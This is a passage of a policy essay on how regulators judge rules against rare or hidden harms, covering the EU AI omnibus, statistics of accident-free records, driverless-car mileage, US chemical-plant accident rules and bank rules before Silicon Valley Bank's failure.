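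The EU has no close equivalent. The Delors Centre notes that, under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, legislators need enough information to judge whether a law is proportionate, but not always a formal impact assessment. The Commission's Better Regulation rules go further, but the Commission can exempt itself from them. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had exempted three sets of proposals, none of them the AI omnibus. They concerned companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy.

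The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases on 23 June. The Commission had called all three sets of proposals urgent, for very different reasons, and the Ombudsman thought almost anything could count as urgent on such a broad reading. The Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. After the Commission replied, the Ombudsman still saw a risk that urgent procedures would become the normal way to make EU law.

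The AI omnibus avoided some of these faults. The Commission published its background paper on the same day as the proposal, and it cited the technical nature of the changes, rather than urgency, as its reason for not doing an impact assessment. But a paper published on time can still leave out the harm that the rules prevent.

Under rule changes announced in April 2026, the European Commission will decide whether a proposal is urgent by considering crises, legal deadlines, the consequences of waiting and any "political context creating a need for urgent action". The last criterion could cover most of what politicians want to do quickly. In *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Alberto Alemanno points out that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, will have no say in whether a proposal is urgent.

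The Commission also created a category of "targeted initiatives", which keep a law's main aims and try to make it work more efficiently. These will get a lighter assessment, and the board will issue recommendations instead of a formal opinion. Alemanno objects that the Commission decides for itself which proposals are targeted. The AI omnibus would probably have qualified, since the Commission described its changes as "optimising". But the omnibus had no impact assessment, so even a light one would have been an improvement.

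Whether a lighter assessment helps preventive duties will depend on what officials put in it. The Commission wants figures to play a prominent role "where available", and companies can usually supply figures on costs. It also wants Parliament and the Council to estimate the effects of their own major amendments. Such an estimate would have been useful for the AI literacy duty, which legislators added to the original Act without assessing what it would cost or achieve. But the Commission's examples of major amendments all add costs or widen a law's scope, and none removes a safeguard.

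The civil society groups that complained to the Ombudsman suggested an easy remedy. When the Commission skips a full impact assessment, it should say what information is missing as a result. For the AI omnibus, it could have written that it did not know how many people the delay would leave unprotected. Legislators would then have known that they were voting without that estimate.

The Commission plans to make more use of sunset clauses, which let a rule expire without anyone giving a reason, whereas the *State Farm* ruling requires a reason for removing a rule. It wants to combine them with clauses that require monitoring and evaluation. For a duty that prevents rare or hidden harm, the monitoring clause matters more than the end date. If monitoring covers only companies' costs, those who want to renew the duty will have no evidence of prevented harm to weigh against those costs.

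## What a record without accidents can show

Both sides in a review can cite a record without accidents as evidence for their view, but reviewers can calculate how strong that evidence is. If the disaster is rare, ten years without one should hardly change either side's mind.

### Ten quiet years

The usual model for rare accidents is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate. If you expect m accidents in some period, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. That chance is 37% if you expect one accident and 5% if you expect three.

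Suppose that a certain kind of disaster would happen once in 20 years on average without a rule, and that the rule halves this to once in 40. Over ten years, you would expect half a disaster without the rule's protection and a quarter of one with it. The chances of a quiet decade are:

Without protection: e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

With protection: e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78

A decade without accidents is likely whether or not the rule works, and only 1.28 times as likely if it does. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Someone who started out thinking the rule had a 50% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 1, should end at odds of 1.28 to 1, or about 56%.

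A ratio of 10 would raise that person's confidence that the rule works from 50% to 91%, but reaching it would require about 92 years without a disaster. The ratio is e to the power of the number of disasters a working rule would be expected to prevent, which is only 0.25 in ten years. If the hazard struck once a year instead, the same rule would prevent about five accidents in a decade, and ten years without an accident would be 148 times as likely if the rule worked as if it didn't. A record without accidents is therefore poor evidence that a rule works unless the accidents it is meant to prevent would otherwise be frequent.

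Critics can add a third explanation: the hazard does not exist, in which case a decade without accidents is certain. If someone starts by giving all three explanations equal weight, such a decade changes their beliefs as follows.

| Explanation | Chance of ten quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is real and the rule halves it | 78% | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| The hazard is real and the rule does nothing | 61% | 33.3% | 25.4% |
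| There is no hazard | 100% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

The belief that the rule works falls slightly, although nothing has gone wrong. The probability that the critics are right rises from 33% to 42%, which is a thin basis for repeal. Even a rule that prevented every disaster would not solve the problem, because a quiet decade would then be certain with or without a hazard, and the record could not show which was the case. These results illustrate Justice Ginsburg's catch-22. Under the original rule, a single disaster during the decade would raise the belief that the rule works to 39%, because it would prove that the hazard is real.

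People's prior knowledge matters much more. An engineer who has studied similar disasters elsewhere might be 80% sure that the rule works, with a 15% chance that the hazard is real but the rule is useless, and a 5% chance that there is no hazard. After the quiet decade, the engineer is 82% sure that the rule works. A sceptic who starts out 80% sure that there is no hazard, with 10% on each of the other possibilities, ends up 85% sure that there is no hazard and 8% sure that the rule works. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they now disagree slightly more. To make progress, they would have to discuss how the disasters elsewhere happened and whether the same conditions exist here.

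A decade without a disaster after a rule is repealed is somewhat stronger evidence that there is no hazard than a decade without one under the rule, because the rule can no longer be the reason. Such a decade is 1.65 times as likely if there is no hazard as if disasters happen once every 20 years on average, so someone who was 50% confident that there is no hazard should become 62% confident. It would take 46 years without a disaster after the repeal for that ratio to reach 10.

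### The rule of three

These calculations assume that we know how often disasters would happen. Often we don't, but the record alone can still limit how high the rate could plausibly be. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, you would expect more than three events, and the chance of seeing none would be below 5%.

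In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations, and advised using it when there are more than 30 trials. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a risk above 3%, but can't tell from that record whether the risk is 2% or 0.02%, which a patient would probably want to know.

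For ten years without a disaster, the upper bound is 0.3 disasters a year, or one every three years and four months. The record therefore cannot rule out an average of one disaster every four years. Showing with the same confidence that disasters are rarer than one in 20 years would take 60 years without one.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. But if doctors had expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and had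 been 95% sure that it was less than five times as risky, the upper bound would drop to 0.11%.

That lower figure also depends on an assumption. At the old agent's risk, you would expect an average of only 0.25 reactions among 167 patients, so seeing none is weak evidence that the new agent is safer. Yet the best estimate of the new agent's risk falls from 0.15% to 0.022%, because the starting assumption put a lot of weight on risks close to zero. Reviewers can't avoid this problem by choosing a neutral starting assumption. Winkler and colleagues show that several assumptions statisticians regard as neutral give very different answers when no events have occurred. With no events in ten trials, the upper bound on the risk can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%.

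They also warn against treating the upper bound as the cautious choice. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in a trial of a screening test for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-alarm rate, which had to be estimated from a record with no false alarms. The rule-of-three bound on that rate implied a chance of illness below 2%, while the best estimate implied about 5%, so a conservative figure for false alarms made illness look less likely. In a simplification review, the same mistake would favour regulation, because almost any rule would pass a break-even analysis that used the highest disaster rate consistent with a short record.

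### The space shuttle before Challenger

Casper and colleagues count nine successful flights before the Challenger disaster of 1986, which includes only Challenger's own flights. The whole shuttle programme had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. The programme's total is the better number to use here because the part that failed was a seal in a booster rocket, and every orbiter flew with boosters of the same design. Under the rule of three, even 24 flights without such a loss are consistent with a risk as high as about 1 in 8 per flight.

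*Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the accident, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. The 24 flights could not settle this disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights is 79% if the engineers are right and almost 100% if the managers are. The ratio is 1.27, nearly the same as for the ten quiet years, so an outsider who had thought the two estimates equally likely should then have given the managers about a 56% chance of being right.

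NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches, to support the managers' figure from flights alone. But the loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two of 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The engineers also had better evidence than the number of safe landings. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the seals or blown past them. In his appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Feynman complained that people had taken the success of these flights as evidence of safety, when the damage showed that the seals were not working as designed. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot does not make the next any safer. A reviewer can learn much more from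 near misses like these than from the absence of a disaster.

### How many miles show that a driverless car is safe

People drive so many miles that even rare accidents eventually produce useful statistics. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The figures below use 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

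| What the test would show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries | Miles, for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

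The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, by dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. A good car could also easily fail the test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of going 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance.

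Human drivers also improve while the test is running. The American traffic death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that only matched human drivers that year would have been well behind them by 2013.

Some safety engineers think the calculation leaves out too much. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, so it makes more sense to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Its author and colleagues redid the analysis on that basis and still found that strong claims are hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

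When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by itself. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out at about three crashes instead of 58. Luck could not plausibly produce a gap that large if Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers. Waymo has therefore driven enough to show that its cars have fewer serious crashes than people do on the streets where it operates, as long as the comparison with human drivers is fair.

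Waymo's results for individual cities show how much the amount of driving matters. It reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three of them because it had none there.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of none if Waymo were no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | About 1 in 20,000 |

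Atlanta's clean record could easily be luck, but Los Angeles's almost certainly is not. For deaths alone, Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the 2013 national rate, you would expect only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has checked the comparison for an earlier period. Because companies report far more minor bumps than people do, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it had 4% more crashes, but it drove too few miles there for the difference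 to mean much.

Other companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so the researchers could not tell whether Cruise, with 50 such crashes, or Zoox, with ten, had the safer cars. Counts without a measure of use can mislead in either direction. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the monthly number of driverless-car incidents rose very slightly while the rate per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the paper divided incidents from several places by mileage from California alone, so the result illustrates the method but is weak evidence of falling risk.

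Even a large number of miles only covers the conditions in which the cars drove. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) replied to a colleague's reading of the RAND figures, adding that they hold only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for human drivers. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its five cities get hardly any snow, so it tells us little about a freeway in a Minnesota winter.

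### Rare extremes and changing systems

For some hazards, losses are heavy-tailed, which means that a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Suppose an industry has one small accident a year that kills one person, and an average of one disaster every 200 years that kills 1,000. On average, six people die each year, five of them because of the disasters. But there is a 95% chance that a given decade contains no disaster, and a reviewer who looked only at such a decade would probably put the death rate at about one a year, a sixth of the true average. If a new rule then halved the number of small accidents, the figures would improve without showing whether the rule had reduced the risk of a disaster. Ministers were in a similar position before the Grenfell Tower fire, when they heard that fire deaths were falling.

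The model also requires a steady rate, which may not hold as the technology changes. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, current and retired, because each version alone would have too little data. Its fleet is now growing fast enough to reduce this problem. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the company drove close to 50 million more in the next three months. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over that distance. A few months of driving are now enough to check whether a new version has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

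Nobody can judge an AI model's potential for catastrophe from a record without accidents. Developers may replace a model within a year, long before a rare disaster would be likely to occur, and last year's systems are a poor guide to next year's. When NetChoice called the harms targeted by California's SB 1047 "entirely theoretical" in 2024, the record it relied on came from models less capable than today's. If the yearly chance of a disaster started at about 1 in 1,000 and doubled every year, there would be a 97% chance of no disaster in the first five years, but about a 71% chance of at least one in the next five. The danger could also shrink as developers improve their safeguards, in which case an old record would make new systems look worse than they are. The record cannot show whether the danger is growing or shrinking, so someone has to test the new systems.

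Even heavy use without accidents is limited evidence that a chatbot is safe. A million people who ask it for recipes and help with emails will uncover its common mistakes, but their use reveals very little about what it would do for someone trying to make a weapon. Copies of one model also share the same faults, so a million copies are not a million independent trials.

Hiring software may harm many people without a single case on record. Suppose a biased program unfairly rejects 100 applicants a year, and one in 1,000 of them ever proves it. Over ten years and 1,000 unfair rejections, you would expect one proven case, with a 37% chance of none. Rather than wait another ten years for a case, an auditor could send the program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnic group and compare the results.

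## Chemical plants: a US accident rule written and unwritten

Since 2017 the United States has adopted, delayed, repealed and restored much the same set of duties for preventing chemical accidents, and it now proposes to cut most of them again. The duties are part of the Risk Management Program, which the EPA runs for roughly 12,000 plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Minovi (2026), who campaigns for stricter rules, compares the process to a "never-ending game of ping pong" in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*. Most of the duties never took effect, which limits what researchers can learn by comparing accidents before and after each change.

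### The four disputed duties

The EPA wrote the programme's main rule in 1996, on instructions from Congress. It covers refineries, chemical factories, food plants and farm suppliers, among others. Each plant must work out its worst possible release, review its past accidents, run a prevention programme and plan for emergencies. The EPA's latest proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would keep most of this. The dispute is mainly about four duties the agency has tried to add.

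In a safer-technology analysis, a plant looks for ways to make its process less dangerous. A refinery that uses hydrofluoric acid, which the EPA describes as lethal at 30 parts per million, might find that it could switch to a safer substance. If not, it could consider blast walls, better alarms or stricter procedures. In a third-party audit, outsiders check a plant that would otherwise audit itself every three years. In a root-cause investigation, investigators look for both the valve that failed and the reason nobody had replaced it. The public information duty lets neighbours find out which chemicals a plant holds and what to do if any escape.

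| Duty | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-technology analysis | Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills | Repealed | Refineries and chemical plants; some must also adopt a safer measure | New processes only |
| Third-party audit | After one accident | Repealed | After one accident | Repeal, or a ten-year trial at plants with two accidents in five years |
| Root-cause investigation | Required | Repealed | Required after an accident | No change |
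| Public information | Anyone may ask the plant | Mostly repealed | People within six miles may ask the plant | An EPA website instead |

### The reasons for each reversal

In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. President Obama ordered agencies to improve chemical safety, and the EPA issued the four duties on 13 January 2017, a week before he left office. The explosion was a weak argument for them because the ammonium nitrate that exploded was not on the programme's list of chemicals, and the EPA did not add it. Federal investigators had also concluded in 2016 that someone started the fire deliberately. But the EPA had other cases, including accidents that investigators blamed partly on poor audits.

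The Trump administration postponed the new duties by 20 months while it reconsidered them. Community groups sued, and on 17 August 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the delay in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA suspend a rule for three months during a reconsideration, and the judges held that the agency could not avoid that limit by using its general power to set start dates. They also found that the EPA had not properly explained why it no longer believed its earlier findings about the benefits. But they confirmed that it could still change the duties themselves if it gave reasons.

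The groups gained little from their victory, because plants did not have to carry out the analyses, audits or root-cause investigations until 2021, and the EPA repealed all three duties in December 2019. The EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) records that key provisions were paused and "most never went into effect".

In its 2019 repeal, the EPA relied on accident rates from New Jersey and a few other places that already required something like a safer-technology analysis. Their rates were no lower than the national rate, so the agency concluded that the requirement would probably not work nationwide. It decided to demand safer technology only from plants where its inspectors found problems.

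Three years later, under President Biden, the EPA looked at New Jersey again and decided that the numbers were too small to support a conclusion, because the state had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries. This was the better reading, because a state that has ten accidents in ten years could plausibly have a true average of anywhere from about 5 to 18 per decade. A duty that halved the number of accidents could easily go unnoticed. But the figures could not support the duty either, so the agency relied on case studies, its own technical judgement and the views of the Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents.

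The resulting March 2024 rule went further than the 2017 rule. It required 662 plants to study safer options and to adopt at least one practicable protective measure, or a combination of measures that protects equally well. These plants were refineries using hydrofluoric acid, and refineries and chemical plants that had recently had an accident or stood within a mile of a similar plant. Most of the new requirements were to take effect in May 2027.

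The second Trump administration announced a review of the rule in March 2025 and published its proposal on 24 February 2026. The EPA wants to remove burdens where no "specific data" shows that a duty has reduced accidents or would do so. There can be no data showing that a duty has reduced accidents if it has not yet taken effect. The agency also argues that redesigning a plant can create new dangers, that owners know their own plants best, and that inspectors can still order changes at the worst plants.

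The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) expected a final rule before the end of the year. On 24 September, the environmental law group Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the changes as proposed.

The dispute over public information involves two rare harms, chemical accidents and terrorist attacks. In 2019 the EPA withdrew most of the duty to disclose because terrorists might use the information to choose a target. But by 2024 researchers had found no terrorist attack on such plants in North America since the 1970s, and the agency had released data from the programme's database on request at least 242 times between 2015 and August 2022. The absence of attacks after these releases is only weak evidence that disclosure is safe, since attacks would be rare anyway. The EPA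 now says it knows of no new data linking the information to crime. It took its public search website offline in April 2025 and proposes to bring it back without the map.

### How the EPA uses quiet plants

In its 2026 proposal, the EPA treats a plant's lack of accidents as a sign that the plant is well run. The 662 plants had 184 accidents between 2019 and 2023, and the EPA calculates from these figures that about 72% of the plants had none. It argues that applying the duties to whole industries burdens the owners of accident-free plants "without providing any tangible benefits".

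But 184 accidents at 662 plants in five years average out to one per plant every 18 years. Even if every plant were equally dangerous, about 76% would have no accidents in five years. So we can't tell from the EPA's figure whether the plants without accidents are safer or have just been lucky.

The EPA makes a similar inference about hydrofluoric acid. Six of the 43 refineries that use it in the relevant process accounted for 89% of the accident costs, so the agency tentatively concludes that most of the others manage the risk effectively. But when a few large accidents cause most of the damage, a few plants will account for most of the cost, even if the others are just as dangerous.

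The EPA also points out that most accidents with effects beyond the fence happened at plants outside the group of 662. The group had 27% of those accidents, though it makes up only 6% of all plants. It had about 40% of all reportable accidents from 2019 to 2023. These shares overstate the group's danger, since some plants are in it only because they had an accident. The group also caused only 6.4% of the property damage in the accidents with effects beyond the fence.

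The agency requires less evidence for the older rules. It states that they "have been effective in preventing and mitigating chemical accidents" and cites the falling number of accidents. It may well be right, but it has no comparison with similar plants the rules did not cover. If a downward trend is enough to show that the older rules work, it is hard to see why the new ones should require specific data.

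### The savings and what they leave out

The proposal would save companies about $235–240 million a year. Most of that, about $169 million, would come from no longer requiring plants to adopt safer measures. Dropping the requirement that plants provide information on request and publicise it would save $12.7 million. Dropping or limiting the third-party audits would save between $1.9 million and $7.5 million.

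There is no comparable total for the harm that the duties might have prevented. The summary of benefits lists clearer rules, less duplication and a better focus on the greatest risks, all without figures. The Office of Management and Budget's online agenda of planned rules even lists lower accident risk among the proposal's effects. Yet the EPA asks for comments on its assumption that cheaper options bring smaller benefits, which would mean that the cuts reduce safety somewhat.

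The agency does use a break-even calculation for the safer-technology duties. Accidents at the plants that would have to adopt a measure caused an average of $277.6 million in damage a year between 2014 and 2023. The duties, including the studies that plants must do first, would cost them $208.9 million a year:

$208.9 million ÷ $277.6 million ≈ 75%

So the duties would have to prevent three-quarters of the damage to pay for themselves, or about 60% if the cost of the studies is left out. The EPA knows of no data suggesting that the duties would prevent even half.

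This is the strongest part of the EPA's case, because preventing 75% of accident damage is a lot to ask of any rule. The register of exempt systems in the EU's AI omnibus cost so little that it would have needed to prevent almost no harm to justify its cost. Supporters of the chemical plant duties need evidence that safer technology can prevent close to 75% of the damage, or that the damage is larger than the EPA thinks.

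The damage is probably larger than the agency's figure, which omits harms that the agency could not express in money. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026) mentions illness that appears long after a release and chemicals that stay in the soil and water. Ten years of accidents may also not include the worst kind. Suppose these plants have a $5 billion disaster once every 50 years on average, and none happened in that decade. Including such disasters would add $100 million to the expected annual damage, and the duties would then break even if they prevented 55% of the total. That is still a large share, and nobody knows whether $5 billion every 50 years is a reasonable guess.

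In 2024 the EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost $257 million a year. It adopted the rule because it expected accidents to become rarer and less damaging, though it could not put a dollar value on all the benefits. Both administrations faced the same gap in the evidence, but the first relied on expert judgement while the second treats the gap as a reason for repeal. The Clean Air Act doesn't resolve the disagreement, since it requires the EPA to issue "reasonable regulations" that prevent accidents "to the greatest extent practicable". The agency accepts that it must give reasons for the repeal, as *State Farm* requires.

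### Are chemical accidents rising or falling?

The EPA says that accidents have steadily declined, Earthjustice disputes this, and news reports in 2026 found a sharp rise. They count different things.

| Source of the count | What it includes | First year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Reportable accidents at plants in the programme | 147 (2014) | 81 (2023) | −45% |
| Earthjustice | Incidents in the EPA's database as of April 2026 | 204 (2014) | 123 (2023) | −40% |
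| Chemical Safety Board | Events that companies reported to the board | 83 (2021) | 133 (2025) | +60% |
| Chemical Safety Board | The same, with a death or serious injury | 60 (2021) | 91 (2025) | +52% |

Earthjustice found 408 more incidents for 2014 to 2023 than the EPA had counted. Most of the gap probably exists because Earthjustice counted every incident in the database, while the EPA counted only those serious enough to meet its definition of a reportable accident. Earthjustice's separate count of incidents that caused harm averages 126 a year for 2011 to 2020, close to the EPA's average of 128 for 2014 to 2018. Earthjustice blames the EPA's use of old copies of the database, which miss many accidents because plants update their filings only every five years. Late reports can't explain most of the gap, because they should affect recent years far more than old ones, yet the EPA's count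 is 28% lower for 2014 and 34% lower for 2023.

Earthjustice is right that the figures for the last few years are incomplete. But by its own count, incidents fell by 22% between 2014 and 2019, and reports for those years should be in by now. It describes incidents as relatively constant, which fits the years since 2020 better than the whole decade. It also makes a fair point about how to measure risk. The EPA gives no figures for the plants' output or operating hours, so it cannot tell whether they became safer or just less busy. Much of the decline came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

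The reports of a rise are based on the Chemical Safety Board's records. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a digest of a news article, puts the increase in releases that injured or killed people at nearly 50% between 2021 and 2025. The original article, Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*, now puts it at more than 50%, probably because the counts differ slightly. For 2025, the trade magazine PCI found 91 such releases in the board's database of 1 June, and the campaign group PEER had found 89.

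An increase from 60 to 91 is too large to be due to chance alone, but some of it may come from better reporting. Companies have had to notify the board only since 2020, and some may have taken time to learn of the duty. Deaths also rose, to 48 in 2025, almost double the 2024 figure, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in Coming Clean's *Serious Chemical Accidents Are Rising in the U.S* (2026). Deaths are harder to overlook than injuries, but a single bad accident can sharply raise a year's total.

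The decline and the rise can both be real. Most of the fall in the EPA's count came before 2021, the first year in the news reports' comparison, and the count barely changed from 2020 to 2023. The board's records also include plants outside the programme. In May 2026 a tank at a paper industry plant in Washington state imploded and killed 11 people. The EPA responded that its proposal did not cover that accident, according to *Dangerous Chemical Plant Disasters Spotlight Trump's Deregulatory Efforts* (Frazin, 2026) in The Hill. If so, the deaths are not evidence against the proposal, though they may be a reason to extend the programme to more plants.

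### What the counts can say about the duties

None of these counts can show whether the disputed duties work. Accidents fell while the safer-technology and audit duties were postponed, repealed or not yet due, so the duties could have contributed only where companies made changes early in expectation of them. For the same reason, a rise in accidents after 2021 shows neither that the duties had failed nor that they would have prevented those accidents. That would require reviewing each accident to judge whether a safer process or an outside auditor would have made a difference.

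The EPA can fairly argue that fewer accidents leave fewer for the duties to prevent, which makes a duty with a fixed cost harder to justify. But the decline does not show that the plants no longer need the duties, because its causes are unknown and may not last.

The EPA has changed its mind so often that it has also prevented itself from learning. One of its reasons for scrapping third-party audits is that its own "inconsistency has caused regulatory uncertainty", which it attributes partly to a lack of data. It would have some data by now if it had let the 2017 audits start. The same could happen with the EU's postponed high-risk AI duties if the lack of evidence at the 2029 evaluation becomes an argument for postponing them again or cutting them.

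The EPA's alternative proposal for audits is much better. Plants with two accidents in five years would need an outside auditor, the agency would collect data on the results, and the duty would expire after ten years unless the EPA renewed it. But the EPA's suggested test, which compares each plant's accidents before and after its audit, is flawed. Plants that have just had two accidents have usually been unlucky as well as badly run, so most will have fewer accidents afterwards even if the auditor does nothing useful. Of 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 65% did not have another within ten years.

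To avoid this, the EPA could pick half of the eligible plants at random for an outside audit and let the rest audit themselves. Only 57 plants had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023, so there might be little more than a hundred such plants in ten years. With so few, the EPA could detect only a large difference in accidents between the two groups. It could learn more by comparing how many serious faults inspectors later find in each group.

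### The EU's chemicals omnibus

The EU has been simplifying a different kind of chemical rule, which protects people from exposure that harms them slowly. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed an omnibus amending rules on hazard labels, cosmetics and fertilisers, which it expected to save industry at least €363 million a year. Legislators first postponed new label requirements, such as minimum font sizes, until 2028. The Commission also wanted to give cosmetics companies more time to remove ingredients that the EU has classified as causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, and to change the conditions for exempting these ingredients.

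An explosion has a date, a place and a list of casualties. By contrast, suppose 10 million people use a face cream with a newly classified ingredient, and each extra year of use gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. A one-year delay in removing the ingredient would eventually cause ten cancers, spread over several decades. Europeans get about 2.7 million new cancer diagnoses a year, so the extra cases would be undetectable in any registry.

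Yet regulators have some evidence about cosmetics that they lack for chemical explosions. The EU can classify a substance as a carcinogen from animal studies, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Such studies often show roughly how the risk grows with the dose, and companies know how much of the product they sell. From these figures, officials could estimate how many cancers a delay might cause and publish the number next to the savings.

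## Banks: loosened rules, a failure and a disputed cause

Bank regulators have already estimated the cost of a harm that is hard to see. A banking crisis happens in any one country about once every 20 to 25 years, but the rules meant to prevent crises make loans slightly more expensive even in years without one.

### Capital, liquidity and stress tests

Suppose a bank lends out $100, of which $92 comes from depositors and $8, its capital, comes from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders bear the loss, but if they fail to repay $10, the bank cannot pay all its depositors back. Capital rules set a minimum for the shareholders' part, usually as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk so that a business loan counts for more than a government bond.

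A bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash, because depositors can withdraw their money at any time while mortgage borrowers take decades to repay. Liquidity rules therefore require banks to hold cash and assets they can sell quickly. The best known, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires enough to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, calculates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the result to set part of that bank's capital requirement.

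### The 2018 law and the 2019 rules

During the 2007–09 crisis, governments rescued large financial firms because they feared that one failure would bring down others. Congress responded in 2010 with stricter rules for banks with at least $50 billion in assets (Labonte, 2023, *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*).

In 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion, but let the Fed keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion. Supporters argued that regional banks did simple business, could not cause a financial crisis and would lend more if they spent less on compliance. Greg Becker, the head of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), had asked the Senate for a higher threshold in 2015, saying that banks like his posed no risk to the system. No insured American bank failed in 2018, which helped the supporters' case. The Congressional Budget Office warned that the law would slightly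 raise the small chance of a large bank failing, but few legislators will vote against a popular bill for that reason.

The Fed then "tailored" its rules in 2019 by sorting large banks into four categories. Banks in the lowest category, which SVB later joined, faced fewer stress tests and in most cases no liquidity coverage ratio requirement. The Fed had already raised the asset threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years.

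### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology companies and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure, the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly with deposits too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. A $100 bond that pays 1.5% a year for ten years is worth only about $80 if new bonds pay 4%.

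On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Together, these amounts were about 85% of all deposits. California closed the bank on 10 March. By comparison, customers withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

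### What the old rules would have shown

In its review of April 2023, the Federal Reserve worked out how SVB would have done under the rules as they stood before 2018.

| Earlier requirement | Result for SVB |
|---|---|
| Full liquidity coverage ratio | Too low in every month from March 2022; 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023 |
| Stable funding for one year | Met |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale count against capital | Capital ratio of 10.4% instead of 12.1% |
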